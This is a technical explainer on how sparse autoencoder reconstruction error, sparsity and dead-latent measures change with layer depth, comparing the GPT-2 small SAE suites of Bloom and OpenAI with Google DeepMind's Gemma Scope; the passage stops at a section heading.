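# How sparse autoencoder quality changes with layer depth: reconstruction error, sparsity and dead latents

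## What is measured at each layer, and how the measures can mislead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, hoping to split them into parts that a person can interpret. Each SAE covers one place in the model, so to cover a whole model, researchers train a suite of SAEs, one for each layer, using the same recipe. The SAEs in a suite vary in quality, and practitioners often describe the middle and late layers as harder to reconstruct. Whether that description holds depends on the measure, because some common measures change with depth for reasons that have little to do with how well the SAE has learned its layer.

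### The residual stream and the autoencoder

Current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for every token, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the stream. With $a_\ell$ for the attention output and $m_\ell$ for the MLP output, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

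$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

After the last layer, the model turns this vector into probabilities for the next token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents Google DeepMind's suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A single block typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream. SAEs are also trained on attention and MLP outputs, but most comparisons across depth concern the residual stream.

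Reading the stream one coordinate at a time does not get far. Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, put down to superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons, each feature as a combination of many neurons. An SAE therefore works with a dictionary much larger than the vector itself. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes $M$ numbers, with $M$ far above $n$, and the decoder builds a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from them:

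$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction. The direction together with its activation $f_i(x)$ is a latent, and $M$ is the width of the SAE. ("Feature" is best kept for whatever the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not match.) Training minimises a loss of the form

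$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, $S$ punishes using many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

### Who decides how many latents fire

The average number of active latents per token is the L0 of the SAE:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x)\|_0 .$$

A higher L0 makes reconstruction easier, so anyone comparing layers has to know how L0 was determined. The method differs between the three common kinds of SAE.

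In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the ReLU function, which sets negative encoder outputs to zero, and penalized the L1 norm, the sum of the latent activations. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, but learns the resulting L0 only after training. The same $\lambda$ can produce very different L0 values at two layers, partly because the penalty has less effect on longer activation vectors. L1 also penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so minimizing the loss leads the autoencoder to underestimate every active latent, a bias called shrinkage.

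TopK SAEs are trained on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is chosen directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) count this as an advantage because it makes models simpler to compare. The drawback is that every token gets the same $k$, whether its activation is simple or complicated.

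Each latent in a JumpReLU SAE has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents, $\lambda\|f(x)\|_0$. This number is piecewise constant in the threshold and so provides no gradient, so the paper estimates the gradient of the expected loss from the encoder values within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. As with an L1 penalty, L0 is an outcome of training, although the penalty now acts on it directly, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token. To obtain a particular L0, one trains several SAEs with different $\lambda$ and takes the one with the nearest L0.

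### Squared error and the length of the vector

The plainest measure of fidelity is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

Some authors sum the reconstruction error over the entries of the vector, as here, and others average it, as Bricken and colleagues do, which makes it smaller by a factor of $n$. This factor is constant within one model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between layers.

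Raw squared error can mislead when compared across layers because residual stream activations often grow longer with depth. If every activation at a layer becomes $c$ times as long and the SAE's relative error stays the same, its squared error rises by a factor of $c^2$. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, activation length grows by about 4.5% per layer from roughly layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to a factor of nearly 5 in length and about 24 in squared length. Many other transformers show similar growth, though in some Pythia and GPT-Neo models the length falls again towards the end. A likely reason for the growth is that each block receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which makes it hard to erase old content exactly but easy to outweigh it with slightly larger new content. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw activation lengths vary over multiple orders of magnitude across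 the layers and sites of Gemma 2, and they rescale activations before training for that reason.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) studies how deleting a model's weights affects its SAEs. Its baseline figures for the unpruned Gemma 2 2B show how much mean squared error can exaggerate the decline in SAE quality with depth. Mean squared error averages 0.43 over layers 0 to 8, 2.06 over layers 9 to 17 and 14.29 over layers 18 to 25, a more than thirtyfold increase from the first group to the last. Explained variance over the same three groups falls only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88 to 0.87.

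Explained variance (EV) escapes the problem because it divides by the spread of the activations. Its complement is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error relative to the error of always guessing the average activation $\mu$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\|x-\mu\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{EV} = 1-\text{FVU}.$$

Stretching all the vectors by $c$ multiplies numerator and denominator by $c^2$ and leaves the ratio alone. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio under the name normalised MSE. (Some evaluations leave out the subtraction of $\mu$, which gives a higher EV for the same reconstruction.)

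Still, EV depends on the evaluation set-up. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an entry in a public online catalogue of SAEs, reports an L0 of 80.47 and an EV of 0.75 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The pruning study reports an average EV of 0.88 for the middle layers of the same model. The gap of 0.13 is several times the study's entire early-to-late decline, and it probably reflects a different choice of SAE or evaluation settings more than anything about layer 12. Comparing EVs from different sources therefore cannot support a claim about depth.

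The average lengths in the same entry can also mislead, though less seriously. The reconstructions average 138 and the inputs 149, but this difference is not necessarily shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows that an unbiased but imperfect reconstruction must be shorter than its input on average (in mean squared length). The paper, which introduced gated SAEs, a forerunner of the JumpReLU type, tests for shrinkage by checking whether rescaling all reconstructions by a common factor would reduce the error. The corresponding bias figure for this SAE is 1.00, so rescaling would not reduce it.

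### What happens to the model's predictions

A reconstruction can capture most of the variance and miss a direction the model relies on. The usual check is to run the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at one layer and see how much worse it predicts text. Cross-entropy (CE), the average negative log-probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, supplies the score, and the increase is the delta loss:

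$$\Delta = \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}} .$$

For the layer-12 SAE, Neuronpedia lists a loss of 2.94 with the intact model and 3.05 with the SAE spliced in, a delta loss of 0.11. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises from 18.9 to 21.1, or about 12%.

Many papers report a rescaled version, loss recovered. It needs a third number, the loss when the activation is ablated, usually by setting the whole vector to zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard evaluations for SAEs, define it as

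$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{intact}}} = 1-\frac{\Delta}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{intact}}} .$$

A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs zero scores 0. At layer 12 the ablated loss is 12.44, so the score is $(12.44-3.05)/(12.44-2.94) = 9.39/9.50$, or about 0.99.

That score looks nearly perfect because the baseline is so poor. A model that spread its probability evenly over Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.45, so zeroing the stream at layer 12 leaves the model no better than blind guessing. Almost any reconstruction that preserves a little of the signal looks excellent by comparison. Doubling the delta loss to 0.22 lowers the score only to 0.98. The SAE would have to add 0.95 to the loss, multiplying perplexity by 2.6, before the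 score fell to 0.90. Gao and colleagues reported a starker case with GPT-4. Their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on this scale, yet with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Compression near 1 is a problem because its degree depends on the ablated loss, which varies by layer. In the gated-SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the ablated losses for four residual layers of Gemma-7B, whose intact loss is 2.54. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

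| Layer of Gemma-7B | Loss with the stream set to zero | Loss recovered by an SAE that adds 0.5 to the loss | Loss added by an SAE with loss recovered of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.15 | 0.963 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 30.36 | 0.982 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 19.59 | 0.971 | 0.34 |
| 27 | 12.45 | 0.950 | 0.20 |

Two SAEs with identical scores, one at layer 13 and one at layer 27, would differ almost threefold in how much they degrade the model's performance. At layer 13, the ablated model does far worse than random guessing because it is confidently wrong, which inflates the score of any SAE trained there.

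For single blocks, the distortion is in the opposite direction, and an SAE that adds little loss can still score low. Setting the MLP output at layer 13 to zero raises Gemma-7B's loss by only 0.045, because the residual stream still carries the outputs of the other blocks. An MLP SAE that added just 0.01 to the loss would therefore score 0.78. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that raw changes in loss may be more informative for comparing different parts of a model. They also consider the mean activation a better-justified baseline than zero, because under zero ablation an SAE's score stays positive even as its L0 approaches zero. These choices don't affect rankings at a single site, where loss recovered is just delta loss shifted and rescaled, but they can reverse rankings across layers.

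When only loss recovered is available, its shortfall from 1 shows differences between layers more clearly. In the pruning study's averages for Gemma 2 2B, the shortfall roughly quadruples from early to late layers, even though the averages themselves (0.994, 0.988 and 0.977) look almost flat. Without the ablated losses, it is unclear how much of that rise is due to the SAEs.

### Dead latents and firing frequency

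The remaining measures concern the dictionary. The firing frequency of latent $i$, which Bricken and colleagues call feature density, is the fraction of tokens on which it is active:

$$p_i = \Pr_x\,[\,f_i(x) > 0\,], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = L_0 .$$

The second equation holds because the firing frequencies of all the latents add up to the average number of latents that fire on each token. The mean frequency for the layer-12 SAE is therefore $80.47/16{,}384$, or about one token in 200. Very few latents may fire at close to this rate, since frequencies span many powers of ten.

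A latent that never fires is dead. "Never" requires a window of tokens, and authors choose different ones. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million silent tokens. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the percentage as

$$\text{dead} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{m_i \le \epsilon\},$$

where $m_i$ is the largest absolute activation of latent $i$ during 10,000 training steps (10 to 50 million tokens) and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The paper also tracks latents that stay silent within a single batch, and warns that this number is noisy because rare but meaningful latents land in it.

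A dead-latent rate means little without the number of tokens over which it was measured. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $p$, it stays silent through $T$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 therefore has about a two-in-three chance of staying silent through a batch of 4,096 tokens. One that fires on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of appearing dead even over 10 million tokens. Topics cluster in real text, so long silences are more likely than this rough estimate suggests. A short measurement window will therefore overstate the number of dead latents in a layer with many rarely firing ones.

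Researchers plot a histogram of $\log_{10} p_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, to show how often latents fire across the whole dictionary. The horizontal axis runs from latents that never fire on the left to those that always fire on the right, and the height of each bar is the number of latents. Latents that fire on one token in a hundred appear at −2, and those that fire on one in 100,000 appear at −5.

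Dead latents cannot be plotted on a log-frequency axis, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Plotting code either drops them or adds a tiny constant, which puts them in a spike at the far left. The number of tokens sampled helps distinguish this spike from rare latents. Neuronpedia lists a sample of 4,096,000 tokens for its sparsity statistics. In a sample of that size, a latent that fires once has a log10 frequency of −6.6, so any bars further left contain only dead latents.

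The bulk of the dictionary lies to the right of the spike, sometimes in two humps. In one SAE on a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a hump near $10^{-7}$ and another near $10^{-5}$. Almost every latent they looked at in the hump near $10^{-5}$ was interpretable. Almost none were in the other hump, which they took to be an artefact of training. They call the interpretable hump the "high density cluster", which can be confusing because a latent in it may fire on only one token in 100,000.

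"Dense" now usually refers to latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which lie to the right of −1 on the log10 frequency axis. Rajamanoharan and colleagues find in the JumpReLU paper that these latents tend to be less interpretable and make up less than 0.06% of an SAE with about 131,000 latents. That is at most 79 latents, which are barely visible in a histogram. But 79 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens add about 8 to L0, a noticeable share when L0 is 50 or 80. Two layers with the same L0 can therefore differ considerably in how much of it comes from sparse latents.

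### When two layers can be ranked

Reconstruction error falls as L0 rises, and at a given L0 it falls as the SAE gets wider. Gao and colleagues fit both effects with a single formula for GPT-4, but caution that comparing error across widths is unfair, because more latents loosen the bottleneck. Ranking two layers by error therefore requires SAEs of equal L0 and equal width. Nominal width can also mislead, because some latents may be dead. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

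TopK SAEs trained with the same k have equal L0 at every layer. With L1 or JumpReLU, comparing layers at equal L0 requires training several SAEs per layer and comparing the curves of error against L0, interpolating where the points do not line up. Karvonen and colleagues recommend such a sweep, over L0 values from 20 to 200, for any comparison of SAE methods, because many evaluation scores correlate strongly with sparsity. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between layers. If one layer's SAE has an L0 of 40 and another's has 90, the second may have a better EV only because it has more active latents.

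FVU values are also comparable only when they are computed on the same kinds of tokens. Language models often represent the start-of-sequence token unusually. In GPT-2 XL, its residual vector is far longer than any ordinary token's through the middle of the network and shrinks again near the end. Long vectors weigh heavily in squared error, so one such token per sequence can dominate both the reconstruction error and the variance in the FVU, by an amount that changes with depth. Lieberum and colleagues exclude start, end and padding tokens from both training and evaluation.

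Measured SAE quality also depends on the length and kind of text used for testing. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error was close to zero at the first few positions and rose rapidly after them, so short test passages make an SAE look better. Their SAEs increased the loss least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings.

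## GPT-2 small: one penalty for twelve layers

Joseph Bloom's suite for GPT-2 small, released in February 2024, is the oldest of the main suites. The model is a 12-layer OpenAI model whose residual vectors have 768 entries. L0 varies from layer to layer in this suite, so its table can't be used directly to rank the layers. Trainers have since changed much of the training method, but Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* catalogue still listed the suite in November 2026, and the 2024 figures still describe those SAEs.

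Bloom's post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), describes SAEs trained with the same setup at all twelve layers. Each SAE has a ReLU encoder and 24,576 latents (32 for every entry of the residual vector), and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. The L1 coefficient $\lambda$ was $8\times10^{-5}$ at every layer.

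| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) | Live latents | Loss with the SAE spliced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 4.58 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 41.04 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 51.88 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 74.96 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 90.23 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 108.59 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
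| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 136.07 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 138.05 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 167.35 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 198.42 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 215.11 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 270.13 | 100% | 3.57 |

The intact model has a loss of 3.3. Bloom numbers the layers by the stream that enters each block, so row 0 is the input to the first block and row 11 is the input to the last. The suite has no SAE for the stream after the last block.

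In row 0, before the first block, the vector holds only an embedding of the current token and one of its position, so unsurprisingly a dictionary of 24,576 latents can rebuild it almost perfectly with a dozen of them. From there the unexplained share of the variance grows about tenfold, from 0.85% to 8.88% at layer 10, then drops to 6.70% at layer 11.

The added loss, by contrast, climbs over the first few layers, stays level from layer 4 to layer 9, and climbs again in the last two. The SAE at layer 11 explains more variance than the one at layer 10 but does more damage to the model's predictions. It adds about 0.27 to the loss, which raises perplexity by roughly 31%. Small differences in added loss mean little, and the bump at layer 3 could be noise. Bloom gives the intact loss to only one decimal place, and told a reader that the losses with the SAEs spliced in might come from a very small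 batch at the end of training.

### What a fixed penalty does to longer activations

Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that a single $\lambda$ enforces sparsity less strictly in deeper layers, where activations are longer, because the two terms of the training loss scale differently with activation length.

Suppose an SAE turns the activation $x$ into latent activations $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Now stretch every activation at that layer by a factor $c$. Because the ReLU scales along with its input, the same SAE with its biases multiplied by $c$ produces $cf$ and $c\hat{x}$, with exactly the same latents active. (L1 SAEs normally hold each decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.) The loss becomes

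$$c^2\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda c\,\|f\|_1 \;=\; c^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\|f\|_1\right).$$

The factor $c^2$ doesn't change which SAE minimises the loss, so training on the stretched activations with coefficient $\lambda$ is equivalent to training on the original ones with $\lambda/c$. At a layer whose activations are three times as long, the same $\lambda$ acts like a sparsity penalty one third as large.

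A small example shows the effect on both L0 and explained variance. An activation is the sum of four features in perpendicular directions, with strengths 3, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The SAE has one latent per feature, and $\lambda = 2$. A latent that represents strength $a$ with the value $f$ then adds $(a-f)^2 + 2f$ to the loss. This term is smallest at $f = a - 1$, or at $f = 0$ if the feature is weaker than 1, in which case the SAE leaves the feature out.

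| | Strengths | Active latents | Squared error | Squared length | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 | 2 | 2.80 | 12.05 | 77% |
| Three times as long | 9, 4.5, 2.4, 1.2 | 4 | 4.00 | 108.45 | 96% |

The two activations have the same structure, but the longer one gets twice as many latents and a much better reconstruction. Another post, *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, works out the same imbalance. Its author started by noticing that training loss was far higher in deeper layers.

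Lang's argument can account for the rise in L0 from 12 to 71, but not for the fall in explained variance, since a weaker penalty should improve reconstruction. Bloom noticed the mismatch and remarked that the variance explained "still gets worse with layers".

### The loss in the code

Lang's derivation assumes that the first term is plain squared error, but two readers of Bloom's code found that it rescaled the error, and they described the rescaling differently. One wrote that the code divided squared error by the variance of the activations. The other quoted a line that divided it by the length of the activation after centring, and asked why it took a square root. *Jbloom's workspace* lists the normalisation as "variance" for some of Bloom's layer-3 experiments, but that label isn't enough to tell which formula the released SAEs used.

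The choice matters, because each version shifts the penalty differently as activations lengthen.

| First term of the loss | Its growth when activations are $c$ times as long | Growth of the L1 term | Effective strength of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $c^2$ | $c$ | $1/c$ of the original |
| Squared error divided by length | $c$ | $c$ | unchanged |
| Squared error divided by variance | 1 | $c$ | $c$ times the original |

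If the code divided by length, Lang's confound cancels out and the rise in L0 needs another explanation. If it divided by variance, the penalty was stricter in later layers. That would help account for the drop in explained variance, but L0 should also have fallen.

So none of the three versions could produce the table if the layers were equally hard to reconstruct. Changing the penalty moves an SAE along its layer's curve of explained variance against L0, where explained variance rises with L0. From layer 0 to layer 9, every SAE in Bloom's table has a higher L0 than the one before it but explains less variance. Each layer's curve must therefore lie below the previous layer's, at least in that region. The drop of about seven points between layers 0 and 9 understates the difference, since the layer-9 SAE would presumably explain even less variance with only 12 active latents.

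Two weaknesses of the early-layer SAEs make this conclusion safer. About a fifth of the latents at layers 0 to 2 are dead, so those SAEs reconstruct better even with fewer working latents. Gao and colleagues also found that their own GPT-2 small SAEs needed noticeably more training tokens to converge at earlier layers. If the same is true of Bloom's recipe, a fixed budget of 300 million tokens would have left the early-layer SAEs further from convergence.

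The same reasoning gives only a partial ranking at the end of the network. The layer 11 autoencoder captures more variance with fewer latents than those at layers 8 and 9, so layer 11 is easier by this measure. Its figures almost match those of layer 7. Layer 10 is harder than layer 6 because its autoencoder uses more latents and captures less variance. But layers 9 and 10 cannot be ranked, because L0 and explained variance both fall from layer 9 to layer 10, as they would under a stricter penalty.

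Dividing L1 by L0 gives the average strength of an active latent, which stays between 2.4 and 2.9 from layer 1 to layer 9 while L0 nearly quintuples. If the activations in those layers differed only in length and the penalty acted on them equally, L0 would stay constant and the average strength would grow. So either the penalty had less effect in later layers or the activations there needed more latents, and the L1 column isn't enough to tell which. In the last two layers the average strength jumps to 4.0 and then 4.6 while L0 drops below its layer-9 peak, which looks more like the activations getting longer.

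Later trainers largely avoid the problem by rescaling activations before they reach the SAE. In a guide for researchers, Sam Stevens recommends an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each activation vector, or about 27.7 for GPT-2 small. Scaling every layer this way removes the effect of differences in average length between layers from all three versions of the loss. L0 can still differ between layers because of the structure of the activations or how well training went.

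### The bug in the ghost gradients

The column of live latents has its own history. Bloom first credited the small number of dead latents to ghost gradients, an extra loss term that pushes dead latents towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. The day after publication, Bloom announced that the implementation had an error. For each dead latent, the method should have used the exponential of its encoder value before the ReLU:

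$$\exp(W_{\text{enc}}\,x) \quad\text{became}\quad \exp(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)).$$

This difference defeats most of the extra term's purpose. A dead latent has a negative encoder value on practically every token. The ReLU turns that value into zero, and the exponential turns zero into 1. Small changes to the encoder weights leave the result at 1, so the extra term gives those weights no gradient. The term can still change the latent's decoder direction, but it can't help the latent fire.

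Bloom then ran training with and without ghost gradients and revised the explanation. Earlier SAEs in the project had about 50,000 latents, and Bloom had halved the dictionary after coming to believe that ghost gradients worked. Later layers had so few dead latents because the dictionary was smaller. A correct implementation of ghost gradients did reduce the number further, so the method was sound. The released SAEs were still usable, but they provide little evidence about how well ghost gradients work.

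After this correction, the rise from 80% to 100% live latents mostly shows how well one dictionary size suits different layers. With this penalty, training could not keep all 24,576 latents in use at layers 0 to 3, but all of them were live from layer 6 onwards. Bloom's companion training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, suggests larger SAEs for the later layers. It also notes that the main hump of the firing-frequency histogram moves towards higher frequencies with depth, possibly because later activations contain more features.

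That shift is weak evidence for more features, because it follows from the rise in L0. With the width fixed, a higher L0 means that the average latent fires more often, on about one token in 350 at layer 9 compared with about one in 2,000 at layer 0. Latents that fire more often are also less likely to count as dead. The companion report finds no dense latents after layer 5, so the extra activity there cannot come from a few latents that are almost always on.

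A reader who tried to reproduce the table on only 8,192 tokens found 54% of latents alive at layer 1 and 95% at layer 7, compared with Bloom's 83.4% and 100%. The short sample missed more of the rarely firing latents at layer 1 than at layer 7, so the share of live latents appeared to rise more steeply with depth than it does.

### Passages longer than 128 tokens

The same reader found a much larger discrepancy in loss. On OpenWebText passages of any length, splicing in the layer-1 SAE gave a loss of 6.45, compared with Bloom's 3.33, and the layer-7 SAE gave 4.38, compared with Bloom's 3.45. The layer-1 SAE increases loss less than the layer-7 SAE on short passages but far more on long ones. Explained variance was still higher at layer 1 (95%) than at layer 7 (86%).

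Another researcher, Logan Riggs, traced the disagreement to passage length. When the reader limited the test to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position in the text, and SAEs trained on 128-token passages were never exposed to the vectors for later positions. Early layers probably suffer more because the residual stream still has a small norm there, so the position vector makes up more of it. The reader had also trained an SAE on passages of up to 128 tokens from Pythia, a family of models that encodes position differently. That SAE did not have this problem.

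Two layers are too few to establish a new profile across depth, but they are enough to limit Bloom's loss figures to text of up to 128 tokens. On longer documents, the early layers may not be the safe ones.

The reader also noted that Bloom's code calculated explained variance without subtracting the mean, which tends to inflate the score. Bloom recalculated it for the two layers in question with the mean subtracted and got very similar values, so the omission is unlikely to explain the trend.

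### OpenAI's dictionaries, where L0 is fixed

A better test of the profile would hold L0 constant and remove differences in length between activation vectors. OpenAI's GPT-2 small SAEs, released in June 2024 alongside the scaling paper, do both. They are TopK SAEs, which hold L0 constant by keeping a fixed number of latents for each input. Gao and colleagues also subtract the average entry from each activation vector and scale the result to length 1 before it enters the SAE, which removes the factor $c$.

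Scaling each token separately makes every token count equally, which also removes the distortion from the unusually long vector at the first position. In most layers of GPT-2 small, that vector is more than ten times as long as the others. Without this scaling, it would account for at least 44% of the total squared length in a 128-token passage.

Gao and colleagues plot the per-layer errors for these SAEs in their appendix and describe the curves in words, but they publish no table of the values. The *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* page, where users can download one of the sets, has loading instructions but no metrics. Comparing the errors numerically with Bloom's table would require running the SAEs again.

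The shape of the curve is clear enough, and it agrees with Bloom's. Normalised error is lowest in the early layers, grows with depth, and falls in the last two. OpenAI's SAEs read the stream after each block, so Bloom's row 11 corresponds to the stream after the eleventh of the twelve blocks, where Gao and colleagues also see an improvement. Bloom's penalty is probably not the cause of the long rise in error or the late fall, since a different sparsity method with a fixed L0 produces both.

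In the release with fixed L0, the added loss increases at every layer towards the output, even in the final layers, where reconstruction error falls. In Bloom's release, the added loss stays roughly level from layer 4 to layer 9, while the number of active latents more than doubles, from 33 to 71. The extra latents may have kept the loss level by offsetting a growing sensitivity to error.

Gao and colleagues find no clear relation across layers between normalised error and added loss. An SAE on the last layer can have a lower error than one in the middle of the network and still harm the model's predictions more. Their early trials on the last layer also gave qualitatively worse results than those on layer 8, and they used layer 8 for their other GPT-2 experiments.

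The decline with depth is also specific to the residual stream, where the error keeps growing until near the last layer. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on what individual blocks add to the stream, the error peaked around layer 6. For attention outputs, it fell sharply at the final layer.

The early layers have lower error, but they are not better on every other measure. In a comparison with 32 active latents and a width of 32,768, Gao and colleagues found that simple token patterns explained early latents best. Later layers did better at recovering known features, such as a text's sentiment or language, and removing a single latent from these layers changed the model's predictions for fewer tokens.

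## Gemma Scope: normalised activations and a sweep of sparsity levels

Bloom's suite had one SAE per layer, and its penalty acted on activations of different lengths. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, avoids both problems by normalising the activations and offering several SAEs with different L0 values at each layer. It covers every layer of two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B with 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B with 42. When L0 is nearly equal, the SAEs capture about the same share of the variance through most of the network, but those in later layers add more to the model's loss.

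Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs for the main release, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. They trained SAEs at three sites in each layer, which are the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. Every site in both models has SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on 4 billion tokens, about thirteen times as many as Bloom used. Every site also has larger SAEs, trained on 8 billion tokens, with 65,536 latents for the 2B model and 131,072 for the 9B model. Only a few layers have SAEs with about a million latents (5, 12 and 19 in the 2B model, and 9, 20 and 31 in the 9B model).

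The layer numbers start at 0 and refer to the stream after a block, so "layer 12" means the stream after the thirteenth block. In Bloom's numbering the same position would be row 13.

### One scale for every layer

The SAEs are of the JumpReLU type, with a penalty on the number of active latents. Longer activations weaken this penalty even more than they weaken an L1 penalty, because the number of active latents doesn't grow at all when the activations (and the SAE's biases and thresholds) become $c$ times as large:

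$$c^2\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_0 \;=\; c^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{c^2}\,\|f\|_0\right).$$

The effective penalty is therefore $\lambda/c^2$, compared with $\lambda/c$ for L1. In Gemma 2 9B, the average activation is 3.6 times longer at layer 31 than at layer 9 (444 versus 124), so the same $\lambda$ on raw activations would be about 13 times weaker at layer 31.

Lieberum and colleagues remove this effect by dividing all activations at a given layer and site by one constant $C$, chosen so that the mean squared length is 1:

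$$x=\frac{x_{\text{raw}}}{C},\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2=1 .$$

After this step, $\lambda$ has the same meaning everywhere. With $\lambda = 6\times10^{-4}$, for instance, an extra active latent lowers the training loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.06% of the average squared length. At layer 20 of the 9B model, that setting gave an L0 of about 50.

The scaling also matters for the thresholds, which are trained on encoder values inside a narrow window. A window that is too wide biases the gradient and worsens reconstruction. If the window is too narrow, the gradient becomes so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE doesn't become sparse. Without scaling, a window that suited layer 9 would be 3.6 times narrower relative to the activations at layer 31. With scaling, Lieberum and colleagues could use a width of 0.001 at all layers and sites.

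After training, Gemma Scope multiplies the biases and thresholds by the scaling factor $C$ so that the released SAEs accept raw activations. Squared errors measured on these SAEs are therefore in raw units, and they grow with depth just as they would have without the scaling.

One difference between layers survives. The mean squared length has two parts, the squared length of the average activation $\mu$ and the variance around it:

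$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2=\|\mu\|_2^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|_2^2 .$$

The decoder's bias can reproduce $\mu$ without using any latents, so the latents only have to account for the variance. If $\mu$ made up half of the squared length at some layer, the same $\lambda$ would be twice as strict relative to the variance as at a layer where $\mu$ is zero. Using the same $\lambda$ therefore doesn't treat all layers quite equally, and comparing them at equal L0 is still safer.

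### Curves for spaced layers

Every site has SAEs trained with several values of $\lambda$, so layers can be compared using whole curves of error against L0. In an appendix, Lieberum and colleagues plot these curves for roughly evenly spaced layers at all three sites of both models. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout the networks. A sudden failure at one of the layers not plotted is therefore unlikely, but error could still rise substantially from one end of the network to the other. The paper does not tabulate the plotted values, so the size of any trend has to come from evaluations of individual SAEs.

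### The number in the file name

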